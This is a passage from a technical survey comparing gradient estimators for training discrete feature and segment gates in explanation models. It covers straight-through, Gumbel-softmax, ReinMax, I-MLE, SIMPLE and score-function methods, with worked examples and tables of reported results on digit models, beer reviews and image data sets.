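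The comparison closest to feature gates uses 200 on/off variables and two runs of the model per gradient estimate. On handwritten digits, ReinMax reached a training loss of 98.2, against 102.8 for DisARM and 101.9 for RODEO, a score-function method with stronger control variates. On Omniglot, a data set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the losses were 107.8 for ReinMax, 116.5 for DisARM and 115.9 for RODEO. Liu and colleagues copied the DisARM and RODEO results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods, but followed its setup closely.

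Score-function methods performed best on easier versions of the 128-gate problem, with larger batches or fewer gates. They also did better when the constant was 0.45 for every gate, so that one baseline suited them all, than when it varied between gates. Liu and colleagues argue that ReinMax's slopes carry more information than the loss alone, which matters most when there are many gates and few samples. In easier settings, ReinMax's bias slows it down.

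Wang and Bui compared their new estimators with the older ones on the same six digit models. Both the encoder and the decoder were small networks with two hidden layers, and training ran for 160 passes through the data. These are the test losses for the models with the fewest and the most options per variable:

| Estimator | 24 variables, 4 options each | 8 variables, 64 options each |
|---|---|---|
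| Straight-through | 113.6 | 115.5 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 103.8 | 106.0 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 102.9 | 113.7 |
| ReinMax | 102.3 | 103.4 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 103.3 | 102.8 |
| ReinMax-CV | 102.5 | 103.0 |

The lower-variance versions, ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV, help when each variable has many options, while plain ReinMax is best with four options. An on/off gate has two, so these results give little reason to prefer either version for gates. The two versions could matter more for choosing one segment out of 64. Redrawing the noise also slows computation by about a factor of three, according to Wang and Bui.

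### Why the temperature advice reverses

Liu and colleagues recommend a temperature of at most 1 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax and at least 1 for the plain straight-through estimator and ReinMax. A lower temperature reduces the Gumbel variant's bias, as it does for soft gates. ReinMax is second-order accurate at τ = 1, so changing the temperature can smooth the gradient only by making it less accurate. Their best temperatures on the digit models were between 0.3 and 0.7 for the Gumbel variant and between 1.3 and 1.5 for ReinMax.

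It is easy to reuse a Gumbel-softmax temperature with ReinMax by mistake, because the *ReinMax* software package offers a one-line replacement for PyTorch's Gumbel-softmax function that takes the same temperature argument. Its documentation warns that the preferred ranges differ. Any schedule that lowers the temperature during training should also be removed, as Liu and colleagues did when they added ReinMax to an existing method for designing neural networks.

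Settings tuned on image models may not suit sparse gates. For the gate with f(z) = z and p = 0.05, raising ReinMax's temperature τ from 1 to 1.5 lowers the gradient's standard deviation only from 0.098 to 0.082, but raises its average from the true value of 0.0475 to 0.111. This more than doubles the feature's apparent value while an exactly computed penalty stays the same, so τ = 1 is the safer starting point for gates.

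### A diffusion-based alternative

Gourevitch and colleagues' estimator, ReDGE, replaces Gumbel noise with a diffusion process, the technique behind many image generators. It starts from Gaussian noise and moves towards a discrete choice in a few steps. At each step, it computes the expected final choice given the current noisy point by taking a softmax of the logits plus a multiple of that point. This formula is exact because the probabilities are known, whereas an image generator has to learn the calculation. Backpropagation through the steps gives the gradient.

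With a single step, ReDGE is the same as straight-through, and its variant ReinDGE is the same as ReinMax. The time at which the last step begins acts like a temperature. If that time is too close to the end, almost every starting point leads to a fixed choice and the gradient vanishes, as it does for a Gumbel gate at a very low temperature.

On digit models with on/off variables, Gourevitch and colleagues report these training losses:

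| Estimator | 24 variables | 48 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 108.1 | 99.2 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 94.5 | 88.2 |
| ReinMax | 95.5 | 87.7 |
| ReDGE | 94.8 | 88.8 |
| ReinDGE | 93.7 | 87.0 |

ReinMax and a well-tuned Gumbel variant are about equal here, so ReinMax's lead on variables with many options may not carry over to gates. Its practical advantage is that it worked without tuning the temperature.

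When the diffusion samplers use few steps and a late final step, their samples no longer follow the intended probabilities. One such ReDGE model had an apparent loss of 87.3 on its own samples and 174.5 on properly drawn ones. The losses in the table come from properly drawn samples.

No estimator performed best on every task. When Gourevitch and colleagues used gradients to steer a model towards valid Sudoku solutions, straight-through did much worse than the others. When they steered an image generator towards a text prompt, straight-through was among the best and ReinMax did far worse. Each image consisted of 576 choices, each with 16,384 options. With so many rare options, ReinMax's noise may have outweighed its lower bias.

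## How are gates trained when the explanation must have exactly k features or whole segments?

A sparsity penalty controls the number of open gates only through λ, and Senetaire and colleagues note that a good λ is hard to find in practice. The penalty also makes methods hard to compare, because they may keep different numbers of features. A mask with 14 features will usually predict better than a mask with 2, whichever estimator trained it. Fixing the number at k solves both problems. Chen and colleagues think the user should choose k. The drawback is that k is the same for every input, so at k = 10 the explanation of a review must include ten words even if only one determines its verdict.

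With a fixed budget, there is also no penalty to balance against the prediction loss, so a gradient that is twice as large as it should be for every feature changes only the speed of training. Gradient errors are harmful when they differ between features.

### A fixed budget ties the gates together

Take three features whose gates, if independent, would open with probabilities 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. Their odds, p/(1−p) = e^θ, are 3, 1 and 1. Now keep only the draws in which exactly two gates open. The probability of each pair is proportional to the product of its odds, which is 3 for features 1 and 2, 3 for features 1 and 3, and 1 for features 2 and 3. The total is 7, so the chance that each feature is in the mask, called its marginal μ, is

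$$\mu_1=\tfrac{3+3}{7}=\tfrac67,\qquad \mu_2=\tfrac{3+1}{7}=\tfrac47,\qquad \mu_3=\tfrac{3+1}{7}=\tfrac47 .$$

The marginals add up to 2, as they must, but the gates are no longer independent. If feature 1 is out, the other two are always in, and if feature 1 is in, each of the others is in only half the time.

The same dependence appears in the derivatives. Raising the logit of feature j changes the marginal of feature i at a rate equal to the covariance of the two gates:

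$$\frac{\partial\mu_i}{\partial\theta_j}=\operatorname{Cov}(z_i,z_j),\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(z)=\frac1{49}\begin{pmatrix}6&-3&-3\\-3&12&-9\\-3&-9&12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row sums to zero because any increase for one feature is offset by an equal total decrease across the others. For independent gates, the matrix would have p(1−p) on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Every pair of three features is easy to list, but a 350-word review has about 7 × 10^18 subsets of ten words. The methods below therefore all need to sample a subset and estimate a gradient without listing every subset.

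### Drawing k features without repeats

L2X draws k times from a sampler for a single feature. Each draw is a Gumbel-softmax vector over all the features, with a temperature of 0.1, and each feature's mask value is its largest value across the k draws. Because the draws are independent, two of them can select the same feature, so Chen and colleagues describe the result as a sample of at most k features.

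Repeats are common when one feature dominates. With weights 3, 1 and 1, a single draw picks the features with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and two draws pick the same feature 44% of the time.

*Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) gives an example in which L2X left out some words of the six-word review "read the book forget the movie", despite a budget of ten words. The classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. Ten draws spread evenly over six words would cover all six only 27% of the time. Repeats may not fully account for the missing words, however, because L2X reports an explanation by ranking the features by weight and taking the top k, which cannot repeat a feature. If Xie and Ermon followed that rule, padding must have ranked above the missing words.

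Their own sampler extends the Gumbel-max trick. It adds Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each weight and takes the k largest sums instead of only the largest. In terms of waiting times, it takes the first k features to arrive, so none can appear twice. In the earlier draw, the sums for "wonderful", "ending" and "Slow" were −0.54, −0.11 and −1.94, so with k = 2 the sampler selects "ending" and "wonderful".

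This is the same as drawing features one at a time, in proportion to their weights, and removing each from the pool once drawn. It is not the same as conditioning independent gates on their total, as the example with weights 3, 1 and 1 shows:

| Sampler, k = 2 | Features 1 and 2 | Features 1 and 3 | Features 2 and 3 | Only one feature | Marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent draws (L2X) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.84, 0.36, 0.36 |
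| Gumbel top-k | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90, 0.55, 0.55 |
| Gates conditioned on their total | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.86, 0.57, 0.57 |

Taking the top k has no useful derivative, so Xie and Ermon relax it with k softmaxes in a row. The first gives each feature a share a of one place. Before the next softmax, the method adds ln(1 − a) to each sum, which pushes down the features that already have most of a place. The soft mask is the total of the k shares. (Xie and Ermon print a logarithm of the sums in the first step, which would be undefined for negative sums like these, so they presumably mean the sums themselves.)

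At τ = 1, the draw above gives "wonderful" 0.77, "ending" 1.00 and "Slow" 0.23. At τ = 0.1, it gives 1.01, 0.99 and 0.00. This is nearly a hard mask, but the top two gates are in the wrong order and one is above 1. Xie and Ermon prove that the order is always right when τ is at least 1, and they give a similar example of a reversal at τ = 0.4.

They put this sampler into L2X and changed nothing else. On film reviews, the classifier's prediction from ten selected words matched its prediction from the full review 91.7% of the time, up from 90.7%. With selected sentences, agreement rose less, from 82.9% to 83.2%.

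### I-MLE: comparing two top-k choices

The relaxed sampler still trains the predictor on soft masks. Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi (2021), in *Implicit MLE*, avoid this with a method, I-MLE, that needs only a way to find the most probable subset. For gates, that means taking the top k logits. The method does so twice with the same noise ε, once with the current logits and once after moving them against the slope of the loss:

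$$z=\operatorname{top}_k(\theta+\varepsilon),\qquad z'=\operatorname{top}_k\big(\theta-\kappa\nabla f(z)+\varepsilon\big),\qquad g=z-z'.$$

Suppose the three noisy logits are 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the mask keeps features 1 and 2, and the slopes of the loss are −0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. With κ = 1, the shifted values are 1.6, 0.2 and 0.4, and the second mask keeps features 1 and 3. The gradient estimate is (0, 1, −1), so gradient descent lowers the logit of feature 2 and raises that of feature 3.

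With κ = 0.1, the shifted values are 1.51, 0.38 and 0.13. The top two features stay the same, so the estimate is zero for all three gates. A small κ therefore gives mostly zeros, while a large one gives a biased gradient. *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) adjusts κ during training to keep the gradient near a target size. In ten runs per setting on beer reviews, this method had the highest precision of those compared for all four aspects of the beer, and its prediction errors were close to those of I-MLE.

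The distribution of the sampled subsets also depends on the noise. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each logit gives the Gumbel top-k distribution in the table above, not the conditioned one. Niepert and colleagues designed a different noise whose total over any k features has a Gumbel distribution. Sampling with this noise still only approximates the conditioned distribution, because subsets that share features also share noise.

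### SIMPLE: exact samples and exact marginals

Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *SIMPLE*, show that neither approximation is necessary. Sampling from the conditioned distribution and computing its marginals both look as if they require a sum over all subsets, but the sum depends only on how many gates are open, not on which ones. Let a(i, j) be the probability that exactly j of the first i independent gates open. Then

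$$a(i,j)=a(i-1,j)\,(1-p_i)+a(i-1,j-1)\,p_i ,$$

because gate i is either closed or open. For a 350-word review with k = 10, this takes a table of about 3,500 numbers.

In the three-feature example, a(2, 1) = 0.5 and a(2, 2) = 0.375, so a(3, 2) = 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 7/16. The sampler then works backwards from the last feature. Feature 3 enters the mask with probability a(2, 1) × 0.5 / a(3, 2) = 4/7, its exact marginal. If it does, the one remaining place goes to feature 2 with probability 1/4 and to feature 1 with probability 3/4.

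Backpropagation through the table yields the marginals of all the features, and a further derivative shows how they respond to the logits. SIMPLE is the straight-through estimator with each gate's marginal in place of its opening probability, so the covariance matrix replaces p(1−p):

$$g=\operatorname{Cov}(z)\,\nabla f(z).$$

With the slopes from the I-MLE example, SIMPLE returns (−0.006, 0.110, −0.104). The direction is nearly the same as in that example, but SIMPLE doesn't need a step size or a temperature, and its estimate doesn't drop to zero when the slopes are small. If the loss is linear in the gates, SIMPLE is exact and has no noise. Otherwise it has the same kind of bias as straight-through, because computing the marginals exactly doesn't correct the slopes.

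Ahmed and colleagues measured bias and variance on a problem with ten gates and k = 5, where it is possible to list all 252 subsets. The loss was the squared distance between the mask and a fixed random vector b. They drew 10,000 estimates per method and compared only their directions with that of the exact gradient:

| Estimator | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | None | High |
| Relaxed subset sampling | Present | Present |
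| I-MLE | Very high | Very low |
| SIMPLE | Lower than the other biased methods | Lower than all the others |

They attribute I-MLE's bias to its sampler, which mostly returned the most probable subset. Two hybrids support this. The first combined exact samples with estimated marginals and had less bias than I-MLE but more variance. The second combined exact marginals with I-MLE's samples and had less variance than I-MLE.

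The test loss suits SIMPLE because z² = z for gates of 0 and 1, which makes the squared distance linear in the mask. The derivative 2(z − b) doesn't quite match the slopes of this linear function, because it depends on whether the gate is open. But when all the marginals are equal, the errors cancel on average and SIMPLE has no bias. A predictor with a sharply curved loss would be a harder test.

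With k = 1, SIMPLE is the plain straight-through estimator for choosing one of several options. Ahmed and colleagues found that it had less bias and variance than straight-through Gumbel-softmax and trained an image model to a lower loss. Liu and colleagues found the opposite with their image models. The temperature may explain the difference, because Ahmed and colleagues describe straight-through Gumbel-softmax without a temperature, which amounts to τ = 1, while Liu and colleagues tuned τ to lower values.

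### Results on beer reviews

The standard test for these methods comes from BeerAdvocate, a website where people rate the appearance, aroma, palate and taste of beers. The selector picks k words from a review and the predictor estimates the rating from them. Precision is again the share of selected words that fall inside the human annotations. Ahmed and colleagues report these results for k = 10, with the mean squared error multiplied by 100:

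| Aspect | | SIMPLE | I-MLE | Relaxed subset sampling | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Error | 2.35 | 2.51 | 2.48 | 10.70 |
| | Precision | 66.8% | 65.5% | 52.9% | 30.0% |
| Aroma | Error | 2.23 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 6.68 |
| | Precision | 47.2% | 48.0% | 44.4% | 26.7% |
| Palate | Error | 2.68 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 6.70 |
| | Precision | 44.8% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Taste | Error | 2.11 | 2.38 | 2.18 | 6.92 |
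| | Precision | 42.3% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 32.2% |

L2X has a much higher error than the other three methods. It has the highest precision only for palate, where the standard deviation is 13.6 points, so that result may be luck. Among the other three, SIMPLE has the lowest error each time, but its lead in precision over I-MLE is mostly within the spread between runs. With a larger budget, k = 15 for aroma, SIMPLE has by far the highest precision (53.2%, against 39.6% for I-MLE) but a higher error than both I-MLE and relaxed subset sampling. The baselines' results for appearance, palate and taste are identical to those that Niepert and colleagues published, so Ahmed and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the methods again.

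It is unclear whether exact marginals cause the improvement. Ahmed and colleagues left out a simple straight-through baseline because earlier work had found it did poorly. But *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) passes the gradients directly to the logits, with a projection step. On the same task, it reports lower errors than I-MLE and L2X, and about the same as relaxed subset sampling.

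### A score-function estimator for subsets

All the methods so far rely on the predictor's slopes. Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2025), in *SFESS*, return to the score function, which needs only the loss. For the conditioned distribution, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to a logit is very simple:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\ln P\Big(z\,\Big|\,\sum_j z_j=k\Big)=z_i-\mu_i .$$

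The only change from independent gates is that the marginal μ replaces p. Wijk and colleagues compute the same quantity with a fast Fourier transform instead of a table. They use the leave-one-out estimator with 32 masks to reduce the noise.

The formula is unbiased, but Wijk and colleagues' implementation is slightly biased, as they acknowledge, because it draws the masks with Gumbel top-k, which they chose for speed. In the example with odds 3, 1 and 1, that sampler includes feature 1 in 90% of masks, while the formula assumes 86%. Their printed algorithm also uses the opening probabilities as weights instead of the odds, which lowers the figure to 77%. With either mismatch, z − μ no longer averages to zero, so adding a constant to the loss would shift the gradient. The leave-one-out baseline removes that part of the error. Ahmed and colleagues' table would remove the rest, since it gives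 exact samples with little computation.

Wijk and colleagues tested feature selection by choosing 30 or 50 of the 784 pixels in an image and reconstructing the whole image from them. These are the reconstruction losses over five runs (lower is better):

| Estimator | Digits, k = 30 | Digits, k = 50 | Clothing, k = 30 | Clothing, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed subset sampling | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.336 | 0.320 |
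| Its straight-through version | 0.173 | 0.146 | 0.335 | 0.318 |
| I-MLE | 0.206 | 0.182 | 0.341 | 0.323 |
| SIMPLE | 0.160 | 0.133 | 0.327 | 0.311 |
| Score function, one mask | 0.214 | 0.189 | 0.343 | 0.326 |
| Score function, 32 masks | 0.154 | 0.132 | 0.320 | 0.307 |

The score function is the worst method in every column with one mask and the best with 32 masks, though only barely for 50 pixels of a digit. For generative models of digits, SIMPLE had a lower loss, at 81.9 against 90.0 on the smaller model and 68.0 against 68.8 on the larger one.

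The 32 masks added little to the training time here because the networks were small, but they would add much more if the predictor were a large language model. All the images also shared one set of logits, so the test doesn't show how the estimator works when a selector network chooses different pixels for each image. Wijk and colleagues present score-function methods as overlooked for subsets, but *Leveraging Recursive Gumbel-Max Trick for Approximate Inference in Combinatorial Spaces* (2021) had already trained several of them on the beer reviews, where each review gets its own mask.

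### From scattered words to phrases

A budget of ten words can produce ten scattered words, which may be hard to read as an explanation. Lei and colleagues' penalty on switches between selected and unselected neighbors pushes towards phrases without changing the gates. In "Slow start but wonderful ending", keeping only "wonderful" involves two switches, and keeping "wonderful ending" involves one. For independent gates, the expected number of switches is

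$$\sum_{i=2}^{d}\big[p_i(1-p_{i-1})+p_{i-1}(1-p_i)\big],$$

so this penalty, too, needs no sampling. Its derivative with respect to the probability of "ending" is 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8, because "wonderful" is open with probability 0.9. If a switch and an open gate both cost 0.1, keeping "ending" has a net cost of only 0.02.

Gates with a fixed budget can also be trained to favor phrases. *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) adds terms to the subset distribution that make neighboring words more likely to be selected together. On the beer reviews, this version selected contiguous words and had the lowest error and highest precision of the relaxations tested, while the simpler distributions selected scattered words. Annotators mark whole passages, so some of the gain in precision may come just from selecting words that are close together.

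### One gate for a whole segment

The more direct approach is to give each segment a single gate, which multiplies every feature in it. By the chain rule, the slope for the shared gate is the sum of its members' slopes:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_S}=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}.$$

If the members pull in different directions, their slopes cancel, and the gate responds only to what the segment does as a whole.

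Score-function estimators are also less noisy with fewer gates. In the earlier additive example, grouping 256 words into 20 segments lowers the noise-to-signal ratio from about 16 to 4.4.

Slope-based estimators face a new difficulty. Opening a segment changes many features at once, and a slope measured at one end is a poor guide to such a large jump. Suppose each word in a segment adds 1 to the predictor's logit for the correct label, and all the other words are closed:

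| Words in the segment | True change in loss | Slope with the gate closed | Slope with the gate open | Average of the two slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.380 | −0.500 | −0.269 | −0.384 |
| 2 | −0.566 | −1.000 | −0.238 | −0.619 |
| 5 | −0.686 | −2.500 | −0.033 | −1.267 |
| 10 | −0.693 | −5.000 | −0.000 | −2.500 |

The true change cannot exceed 0.693, but the slope at the closed end grows in proportion to the number of words in the segment. Straight-through overstates the effect of opening the gate by about a third for one word and by a factor of seven for ten words. ReinMax, which averages the two slopes, is almost exact for one word and 3.6 times too large for ten. Because these errors grow with segment length, they can change which segments are selected under a fixed budget when the segments differ in length.

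### Image regions in From Pixels to Perception

*From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) gives another reason to select segments in images. They trained a classifier on an evenly spaced grid of pixels, kept regardless of image content. With 20% of the pixels, it classified small photographs into ten categories with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for full images. A selector can therefore meet a pixel budget and keep accuracy high without finding the informative parts of an image.

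Their method, P2P, first divides each image into about 100 regions of similar color and texture with a standard algorithm that stays fixed during training. The selector outputs a logit for every pixel, and the average over a region becomes that region's logit. Averaging lets one network handle images whose regions differ in shape and number. The selector also outputs a short vector for each region, and the dot product of two such vectors sets how strongly the gates of the two regions vary together. Training uses Gumbel-softmax gates. At test time, P2P keeps the regions whose probability exceeds 0.5 and blacks out the rest.

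The budget is a share B of the pixels, so a large region uses up more of it than a small one. If p̄ is the expected share of selected pixels, the penalty is

$$-10\,\ln(1-\bar p)\ \text{ if } \bar p>B,\qquad 0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The effective penalty λ is zero while the mask is under budget. Over budget, a region covering 1% of the image adds a penalty of 0.14 at p̄ = 0.3. This keeps the expected share close to B but doesn't fix it exactly.

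During training, P2P picks the budget B at random between 5% and 100% for each image and gives it to the selector as an input. At test time, P2P can therefore start with a small budget and raise it in steps until the classifier gives some class a high enough probability (0.8 for ImageNet and 0.99 for the other data sets). Harder images get larger masks, which removes the main drawback of a fixed k.

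Vandenhirtz and Vogt set the budgets of the competing methods to P2P's average and ran each method ten times. Localization here is the share of the selected area that lies on the labeled object:

| Data set, share kept | Measure | Full image | Evenly spaced pixels | REAL-X | P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-10, 40% | Accuracy | 89.4% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 89.5% |
| | Localization | – | – | 33.3% | 47.0% |
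| ImageNet-9, 30% | Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.9% | 89.3% | 94.4% |
| | Localization | – | – | 56.1% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet, 50% | Accuracy | 71.2% | 70.7% | 69.1% | 68.7% |

Random selection would score 25.5% on localization for COCO-10 and 38.5% for ImageNet-9. P2P also did better on localization than every other method tested, but on the full 1,000-class ImageNet it was less accurate than REAL-X and the evenly spaced grid.

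These results support selecting regions, but they provide little evidence about gradient estimators, because REAL-X differs from P2P not only in its estimator but also in its use of single pixels and its separately trained predictor. P2P's adjustable budget also accounts for part of its accuracy, which fell when Vandenhirtz and Vogt gave every image the same budget.

### Stretches of a time series in TimeSeg

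P2P receives its segments from another algorithm. In a time series such as a heart recording, the selector may have to find the segment boundaries itself. *TimeSeg* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an explanation as a set of contiguous segments that together carry as much information as possible about a classifier's prediction. It chooses the segments one after another with reinforcement learning.

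A summary of the method in Paper Notes' *TimeSeg* describes the steps. One network output gives a probability for each possible starting point, and a second gives a probability for each end point that doesn't come before the start. Every sample is therefore a valid segment of at least one point, a condition that is hard to build into a relaxation. The classifier then receives the series with all unselected points set to an average value. The reward for the k-th segment is the drop in loss that it brings, minus a charge for its length:

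$$R_k=f(s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})-f(s_1,\dots,s_k)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{length of } s_k}{T},$$

where T is the length of the series and λ is 0.3. The drops add up to the total fall in loss from the empty mask to the final one, so the sum of the rewards is the usual objective with a price on length.

Selection stops after five segments, or when a segment reduces the remaining loss by 30% or less. For example, if the first segment lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.2, a 71% reduction, selection continues. It then stops if the second segment lowers the loss to 0.15, a 25% reduction.

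TimeSeg trains the two outputs much as FEX does, using PPO with a second network that predicts future rewards as a baseline. It therefore measures the actual change in loss when a segment appears, rather than estimating it from a gradient. This requires only the classifier's probabilities, but TimeSeg has to query the classifier many times during training.

Paper Notes reports that TimeSeg reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.739 on heart recordings where the correct segments are known. The next best method, TimeX++, scored 0.593 even though it has access to the classifier's internals. The margins were much smaller on two artificial data sets (0.645 against 0.636, and 0.499 against 0.467). Limiting TimeSeg to one segment reduced its F1 score to 0.499, so a single segment often misses part of the pattern.

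Unlike fixed-size methods, the stopping rule can end the search too early. If two stretches are informative only as a pair, adding the first doesn't lower the loss, so the search would stop before it reached the second.

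## How can a biased or noisy gradient change which features are selected?

An error in the gradient matters to the reader of an explanation only if it adds a feature to the mask or removes one. With one gate and a fixed predictor, the gate should open if doing so reduces the loss, by f(0) − f(1), more than the penalty λ. A biased estimator replaces this reduction with a different value, and on average training moves the gate as if that value were correct. ReinMax estimates the reduction from the average of the slopes of f at 0 (closed) and 1 (open). Straight-through uses the same slopes but weights them by how often the gate is closed and open.

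### A gate that never quite closes

Tucker and colleagues illustrate the danger of bias using a single gate with the loss (z − 0.45)² and no penalty. The gate should close, as shown earlier. ReinMax closes it, but straight-through settles at p = 0.45.

A Gumbel-softmax gate fails for a different reason. It can take the value 0.45, where the loss is zero, so training favors values that no hard gate can have. At τ = 1, the relaxed loss is lowest at p = 0.375, where it averages 0.082. Hard gates with the same p have an average loss of 0.24, and even the best hard gate has a loss of 0.2025, so the training loss makes the gate look much better than it is.

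In Tucker and colleagues' experiment, all the unbiased estimators reached the optimum, while the Gumbel-softmax gate stayed random. They add that lowering the temperature τ is enough to fix this. In the relaxed gradient for a nearly closed gate, each in-between value s has a weight proportional to ((1−s)/s)^τ, and the weighted average of the slope 2s − 0.9 is 0.1 − τ. The gate therefore closes completely only if τ is below 0.1. At τ = 0.5, it settles at about p = 0.35.

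Andriyash, Vahdat and Macready (2018), in *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions*, repeated the test with a gate that started almost fully open, at p = 0.993. The average Gumbel-softmax gradient had the wrong sign over a large range of p, and the gate never closed. They explain that the estimator samples the slope too often near the gate's more likely value. When the gate is mostly closed, that value is 0, where the slope is negative in this test and pushes the gate open again. Straight-through has the same weakness because it uses the slope at 0 whenever the gate is closed.

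Their remedy, a small code change, differentiates the soft gate with respect to the random number u instead of p. As u runs from 0 to 1, so does the soft gate, and the slopes along the way add up to exactly f(1) − f(0). This removes the bias for a single gate at any temperature. With several gates, some bias remains because the predictor still receives soft values for the other gates.

None of these errors would change an explanation that lists the gates with p above 0.5, since 0.45, 0.375 and 0.35 all count as closed. They would matter if the explanation were a sampled mask, which would include this useless feature 35% to 45% of the time.

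### Bias as a change in the penalty

Rounding doesn't help when the predictor's loss levels off. Take the confident predictor from earlier, with its logit rounded to 6:

$$f(z)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-6z}\big),\qquad f(0)-f(1)=0.691,\qquad f'(0)=-3,\qquad f'(1)=-0.015.$$

Opening the gate reduces the loss by 0.691, but averaging the two slopes gives an estimated reduction of 1.507. For any λ between these values, the gate should close, but ReinMax opens it. At λ = 1, for example, the total loss is 1.002 with the gate open and 0.693 with it closed.

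Straight-through's estimate of the saving shrinks as the gate opens, from 3 at p = 0 to 0.015 at p = 1. It equals λ at

$$p=\frac{3-\lambda}{2.985},$$

and the gate settles there. This is 0.77 at λ = 0.691 and 0.50 at λ = 1.507, so over the whole range where ReinMax wrongly opens the gate, straight-through leaves it more often open than closed.

The bias therefore acts like a change in λ. ReinMax overstates the saving by 0.816, so a penalty of 1 has the same average effect on the gate as a penalty of about 0.18 with the exact gradient. Gumbel-softmax understates the saving for this predictor, because a half-open gate already removes most of the loss and opening it further seems to save little. The next table gives the largest λ at which each method still reports the word, when the gate starts at p = 0.5 and the explanation lists gates that end above 0.5.

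| Gradient | Largest λ at which the word is still selected |
|---|---|
| Exact, or any unbiased estimator on average | 0.69 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.68 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.35 |
| Straight-through | 1.51 |
| ReinMax | 1.51 |

At λ = 0.5, the word is worth keeping, but a Gumbel-softmax gate with τ = 1 settles near p = 0.33 and the explanation leaves the word out. At λ = 0.1, a more typical value, every method keeps it.

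The same error occurs with weaker words at smaller penalties. If the other selected words have already raised the predictor's logit to 3, a word that raises it to 6 reduces the loss by only 0.046. ReinMax uses the average of the two slopes, 0.075, so at λ = 0.06 it would add this word to the explanation even though the penalty exceeds the reduction in loss.

Straight-through and ReinMax share a row value because their average gradients are equal at p = 0.5, so a gate that starts there moves in the same direction under both. The gate cannot then cross to the other side of 0.5, because the average gradient at 0.5 would push it back in the direction it first moved. For one gate and a fixed predictor, the two estimators therefore always give the same result if the gate starts at 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.5. ReinMax can change the explanation only when the gate starts elsewhere, when the explanation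 depends on the exact probabilities, or when several gates interact.

If the error were the same for every feature, a different λ would correct it. But it depends on how sharply the loss curves, which varies between features. Suppose the loss is the sum of two parts, one for each of two features:

| Feature | Its part of the loss | True saving | ReinMax's estimate | Straight-through p at λ = 0.3 | Straight-through p at λ = 0.8 |
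|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ln(1 + e^(−2.2z)) | 0.588 | 0.660 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| B | ln(1 + e^(−0.5−6z)) | 0.473 | 1.137 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Feature A is worth more, so a user who wants only one feature should get A. With ReinMax, any λ low enough to keep A also keeps B, and values between 0.66 and 1.14 keep B alone. With straight-through, the order of the two features' probabilities p depends on λ, so ranking the features by p could put either one first.

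### When the starting point decides

The opposite kind of curvature makes the result depend on where training starts. Take two words that matter only as a pair, so that the loss is 1 − z₁z₂, and give them one shared segment gate. The loss becomes

$$f(z)=1-z^2,\qquad f(0)-f(1)=1,\qquad f'(0)=0,\qquad f'(1)=-2.$$

With a penalty of λ = 0.5 for the segment, the gate should open, because opening it lowers the total loss from 1 to 0.5. ReinMax estimates the reduction before the penalty as exactly 1, so it opens the gate from any starting value of p. Straight-through estimates it as 2p, which exceeds the penalty only if p is above 0.25, so a gate that starts at p = 0.2 closes and stays closed.

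In the earlier example, the pair had two separate gates, and even the exact gradient closed both. With a shared gate, the exact gradient no longer causes this problem, but the straight-through estimator does.

Noise can also push a gate into the trap. At p = 0.3, the average straight-through gradient still raises p. But the gate is closed in 70% of draws, and when it is, the loss has zero gradient and the penalty lowers p. A long enough run of closed draws takes p below 0.25, where the average gradient also lowers p.

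In this example, a Gumbel-softmax gate with τ = 0.5 opens from any start because its values between 0 and 1 pick up some of the slope that straight-through misses at 0. But Gumbel-softmax can fail on other losses. Andriyash and colleagues negated the earlier loss to −(z − 0.45)², so the gate should open. When they started it at p = 0.007, the Gumbel-softmax gradient kept it closed. Straight-through would close it from any start below 0.45.

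Starting all logits at 0 avoids the trap at 0.25 only if the predictor is already useful. Early in joint training, an untrained predictor gains little from any word, so the gate updates come mainly from the penalty. The gate probabilities may have fallen well below 0.25 by the time the predictor has learned to use the pair. Delaying the penalty would give the predictor time to learn first.

It's hard to tell in advance whether bias will help or hurt when many gates interact. Andriyash and colleagues trained 1,000 gates to find a large clique, a set of points that are all linked to one another, in a network with 450,000 links. Their loss had an adjustable constant κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 0.1, the bias of Gumbel-softmax trapped the gates in poor solutions, while their less biased estimators found a good one. At κ = 0.9, the same bias helped the gates reach a good solution faster. With the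 less biased estimators, the size of the final clique varied less with κ.

### Two copies of the same feature

Even an unbiased gradient can't determine which feature to report when two features carry the same information. Suppose the loss is (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂), which is zero if either feature is selected, and each selected feature adds a penalty of λ = 0.2. The total loss is 1 with neither feature, 0.2 with either one alone and 0.4 with both, so the two single-feature masks are tied for best.

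The exact gradient for the first gate, including the penalty, is

$$p_1(1-p_1)\,(p_2-0.8),$$

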